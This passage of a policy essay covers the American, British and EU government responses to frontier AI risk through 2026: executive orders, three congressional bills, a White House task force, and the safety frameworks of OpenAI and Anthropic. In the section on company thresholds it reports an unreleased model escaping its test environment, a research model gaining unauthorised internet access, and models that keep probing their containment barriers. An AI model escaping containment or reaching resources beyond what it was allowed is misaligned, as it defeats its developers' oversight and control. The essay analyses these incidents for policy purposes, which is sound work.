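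That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software. Before Mythos was released, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of the big AI and technology companies about security, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*. In May the Commerce Department announced that a new task force would test models before the public could use them, which *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* calls a sharp reversal.

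The White House then had trouble settling on a policy. CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers but soon had to take the announcement down, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). The White House withdrew a draft executive order hours before the signing ceremony, Lawfare reports. A former Trump White House official told The Hill that the "flip-flopping" showed nobody was clearly leading the agenda.

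Trump signed an order on 2 June that directs federal agencies to devise a classified test of how well models can hack, and to use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points to a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. The order gives no role to CAISI, the office with the most experience of such testing.

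Officials have gone further than the order. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes government approval before release as the administration's current approach.

Congress moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. By then the summer's incidents had prompted new warnings. On 13 September Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had been hearing about an existential threat from AI for years and was not sure everyone in Congress had. Three days later a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for binding safety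 standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further.

At the end of September the White House obtained a voluntary agreement from the heads of several AI companies, which Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October he named the leaders of a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force commissioned a report on the risks but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

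In early December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to dates for carrying out the accord. Each promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

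### Britain and the European Union

The British government responded to the warnings of 2023 by trying to find out more. It held an international summit at Bletchley Park that November and founded the testing institute now called the AI Security Institute. It also asked companies how they would manage the risks. OpenAI (2023) submitted an account of its policies before the summit, and companies made further promises at a second meeting in Seoul in 2024. A new British government said in July 2024 that it would legislate to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

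The European Union passed the AI Act, which was already in draft when ChatGPT appeared. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how lawmakers scrambled in 2023 to extend it to generative models. The Act came into force in 2024, and its duties for the makers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its safety practices fit the Act's code of practice and a Californian law on frontier AI, so the Act has at least changed what a leading company publishes. It is much harder to say whether the Act has made a dangerous model less likely, since none of its duties prevented the incidents of 2026.

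CSIS also reports that international meetings on AI have since shifted their focus from safety to investment and national sovereignty. But British testing continued and produced much of the best public evidence on hacking. A testing institute can only improve the warning, and someone else has to decide how to respond.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

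| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can limit how fast capabilities grow |

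The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the bills and the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people. CAISI could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

Under the Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. British tests had shown models improving greatly at hacking in little more than that time. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

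### Why the response has been slow

Missing information partly explains how governments first responded to warnings about AI. In 2024, published tests showed models hacking at a beginner's level, so paying for more tests was a sensible response. Missing information explains less of what governments did later, because American and European officials could read the same published research, yet the Americans repealed a reporting rule in the year the Europeans began to apply one.

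Disbelief explains 2025 better. The months of dismissals that Bullock describes are stronger evidence of it than the repeal of the reporting rule. The repeal does suggest disbelief, because sharing test results takes little effort and even a small probability of serious harm would justify it. A government that thought the danger unlikely but possible could have kept the rule and dropped the parts of Biden's order that it considered burdensome. But new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders wholesale, and Trump did so within hours of taking office, so he may never have weighed this rule separately. The repeal also removed a source of evidence that might have corrected the administration's view, much as Israeli commanders moved intelligence collectors away from Gaza because they thought Hamas was deterred.

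Since April 2026 the main obstacle has been disagreement about what to do. Bessent pressed his colleagues to take the models' hacking ability seriously, and the leaders of Trump's task force have told companies that they will not tolerate late reports of incidents. Yet *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a Cabinet so divided that reconciling its factions is part of the task force's job. Outside the government, Bullock thought the Great American AI Act, an earlier House proposal, was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good because it would have overridden state laws.

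George and Holl would probably suspect that some of this disagreement is disguised reluctance to act. Officials who have promised rapid growth from AI, and businessmen who sell it, have a reason to find fault with every remedy. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that for several days observers believed David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, and Elon Musk had successfully lobbied to kill the June order. Musk's company SpaceX develops AI models. But Bullock and the groups that wrote to the Senate had no such interest, and they disagreed with the House proposal because of its contents. The dispute over state laws was real, and all three December bills have now settled it in the critics' favour.

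It is too early to call the whole record a failure. Washington went from dismissing the danger to testing models and drafting three strong bills in about eight months, which is quick for a government that has suffered no disaster. The 15 months before Mythos are harder to defend. By late 2025 Anthropic had publicly reported a Chinese spying campaign that used Claude, and the government still did not require companies to report such incidents to it.

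### Indicators and a named official

Each explanation of surprise suggests a different reform. If officials miss dangers because the evidence is mixed, they should decide in advance which results will count as a warning, as Cold War analysts did with their indicator lists. The closest American equivalent is the classified test in Trump's June executive order. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the test's results will determine which models the voluntary access scheme covers.

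The test was due on 1 August. The White House later said that officials had finished the framework on time, but it disclosed neither the contents nor who had reviewed them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Some secrecy is justified, because developers could otherwise train their models to stay just below the threshold. But if nobody outside the government knows the threshold, officials can move it when a model crosses it. Giving a sealed copy to a congressional committee would prevent that without helping developers. The test also covers only hacking, so it would give no warning of a model that was dangerous in some other way.

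The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth would need a much better measure than now exists. A regulator could hardly enforce them with one as imprecise as METR's time horizons were in early 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He argued for competing verifiers instead of fixed rules.

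If warnings fail because leaders don't believe them or avoid deciding about them, someone has to be responsible for the decision. Jen Easterly, who led the government's cyber-defence agency from 2021 to 2025, proposed this in August 2026 in the article that compared the summer's incidents with those of 2001, reprinted by the Oman Observer. She wants a council of company engineers and senior intelligence and security officials to meet every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including what spies have learned about Chinese models. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most plausible dangers, the evidence for and against them, and steps to reduce the risks.

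The assessment would go to one senior White House official with the authority to order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly argues that this needs neither a new agency nor a new law. Her former agency ran a group in which competing technology companies shared information about cyberattacks. She thinks its main weakness was that nobody had to act on what it learned.

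Her council would ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the latest signals is, and what the government should do if it were true. That is useful for officials with what Schelling called a "poverty of expectations". But asking every week would produce an alarming story every week, and Friedman's survey suggests that officials tend to believe whichever possibility they are asked about. The council should therefore also estimate how likely each story is, and how likely the same signals would be if the story were false.

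Trump created his task force less than six weeks after Easterly's article appeared, and it partly resembles her council. An intelligence chief chairs it, and one of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. But four people lead it, and it has a 120-day deadline, whereas she wanted a decision every week.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that because nobody knows how AI will develop, national security leaders should prepare for crises it could cause this decade, whether or not they expect rapid progress. They point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the attacks of 11 September, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those forces might take.

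A sceptical minister can agree to this without admitting that he was wrong about AI. George and Holl thought leaders resist warnings because of the burden of believing them, and a plan reduces that burden. Betts objected that assuming the worst makes precautions ruinously expensive, but this applies mainly to a government that acts on all its plans at once. Writing the plans takes a few officials and some exercises. The more serious risk is that they go unused, as Finkelman's order did after July 2022.

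### Access and the review of inaction

If governments lack precise information, they need access to models that the public cannot see. The voluntary 30-day period in the June order would help with a model that a company is about to sell, but it would not have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, because the model responsible was still in testing and had no release date. Of the current proposals, the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators come closest to covering that case. Schiff, whose own bill relies on independent verifiers, has called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he has heard.

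The value of access depends on the staff who use it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal testing before release, warned that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed. It also questioned the plan to create a private industry of assessors. It thought the government might do the work faster and more independently itself, because there were only about five frontier companies to examine.

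If surprises come from avoidable errors, officials should have to account for the warnings they set aside before a disaster forces them to. Various proposals would review nearly everything companies do, but none of the main American ones would regularly review what officials failed to do. The task force directs its threats about late notification and inadequate correction at companies, although the gap in the 2025 record was a government's.

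Such a review could be simple. When a testing institute reported that a model had crossed a threshold, the responsible official would record the decision, the reasons for it, and what evidence would change it. Each year an inspector would examine a sample of these records, including some about warnings that came to nothing. This would supply a count of false warnings that were as urgent as the true ones, which nobody has yet published for Israel. It would also show whether officials were rejecting warnings on their merits or leaving them unread. The inspector would have to come from outside the chain of command, because Israel's formal means of dissent did not prevent the surprise attack in 2023.

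### Company thresholds and two tests of them

Companies that build AI have tried something like the graded responses that Wohlstetter wanted governments to prepare in advance. In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability and states how it will test models for that ability and what it will do when a model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, the company will not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework therefore specifies when the leaders must make a decision but gives them considerable freedom in what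 they decide.

OpenAI slowed or paused some of its own work twice in 2026. In August it slowed its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Then a research model gained limited access to the internet, and from 20 September to 1 October the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent and "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

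OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. It also describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had said that it would end its pause only when it was confident of having additional safeguards.

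This is a good example of a graded response, and it worked quickly. But an accident triggered it, not a threshold crossed in a planned test. OpenAI acted after its model had reached the internet, and a safety framework is supposed to work before that happens. The company also paused for only eleven days to fix a known fault, which is weak evidence of whether it would stop for a year.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without that promise.

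When Anthropic (2026) announced a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said that it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new version would make the company's decisions more open and accountable. The new policy (Anthropic, 2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviewers, and separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. One appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who gave the reason more plainly, saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

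One can defend the change in Wohlstetter's terms. Stopping all training is a drastic response of the kind she expected leaders to put off, and a company with several milder options might act sooner. But she wanted those options fixed beforehand, and a promise to respond flexibly leaves them open. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Regular revision is sensible because the technology changes so fast, but thresholds that a company can rewrite in a month do little to bind it.

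The executive's explanation is about cost. Disbelief in the danger had little to do with the decision, since Anthropic continued to warn the public about it. The case also affects governments directly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that California, New York and the EU all based their own rules on company frameworks. A law that only required a company to publish and follow a framework would have let Anthropic drop its promise to pause.

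### False alarms, rivals and capture

Critics of stronger measures say that the warnings may be wrong. Lawfare reports that some cyber-security experts considered the panic over Mythos and its OpenAI counterpart premature and unjustified. Even if they are right about those models, a precaution with a low action threshold is worth taking when most alarms are false. Requiring companies to report incidents is one such precaution, but a government should want much stronger evidence before it uses the SAFE AI Act's power to ban automated AI research. Easterly also writes that not every warning calls for drastic action.

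A harder objection is that a country or company that slows down will lose its lead. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge, and Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no single company could slow down without government involvement. A law binding every American developer would remove the problem among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones. A short delay can take up little of that lead. The British institute estimated that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were at least four months behind in hacking, and OpenAI's September pause used up less than a tenth of that. Nobody has a comparable answer for a long pause, which would need either an agreement with China or a judgment that the models were more dangerous than losing the race.

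Regulators would also depend on the companies for evidence, staff and advice, and might come to see the danger as the companies do. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress in the autumn. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI's published plan, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, would build on CAISI and the companies' existing voluntary commitments. Government evaluators inside the companies would reduce regulators' dependence on them, particularly if public money paid for the evaluators.

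They would also give more power to officials who may have motives of their own. The Brennan Center reports suspicions that the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 partly because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Allies of the administration deny that this was a motive. The Center for American Progress therefore wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure and a right to challenge it in court, and possibly a way for Congress to overrule it. Court review could delay an urgent order, but the government could avoid most of that delay by letting the order take effect at once and expire unless a judge upheld it within a few weeks.
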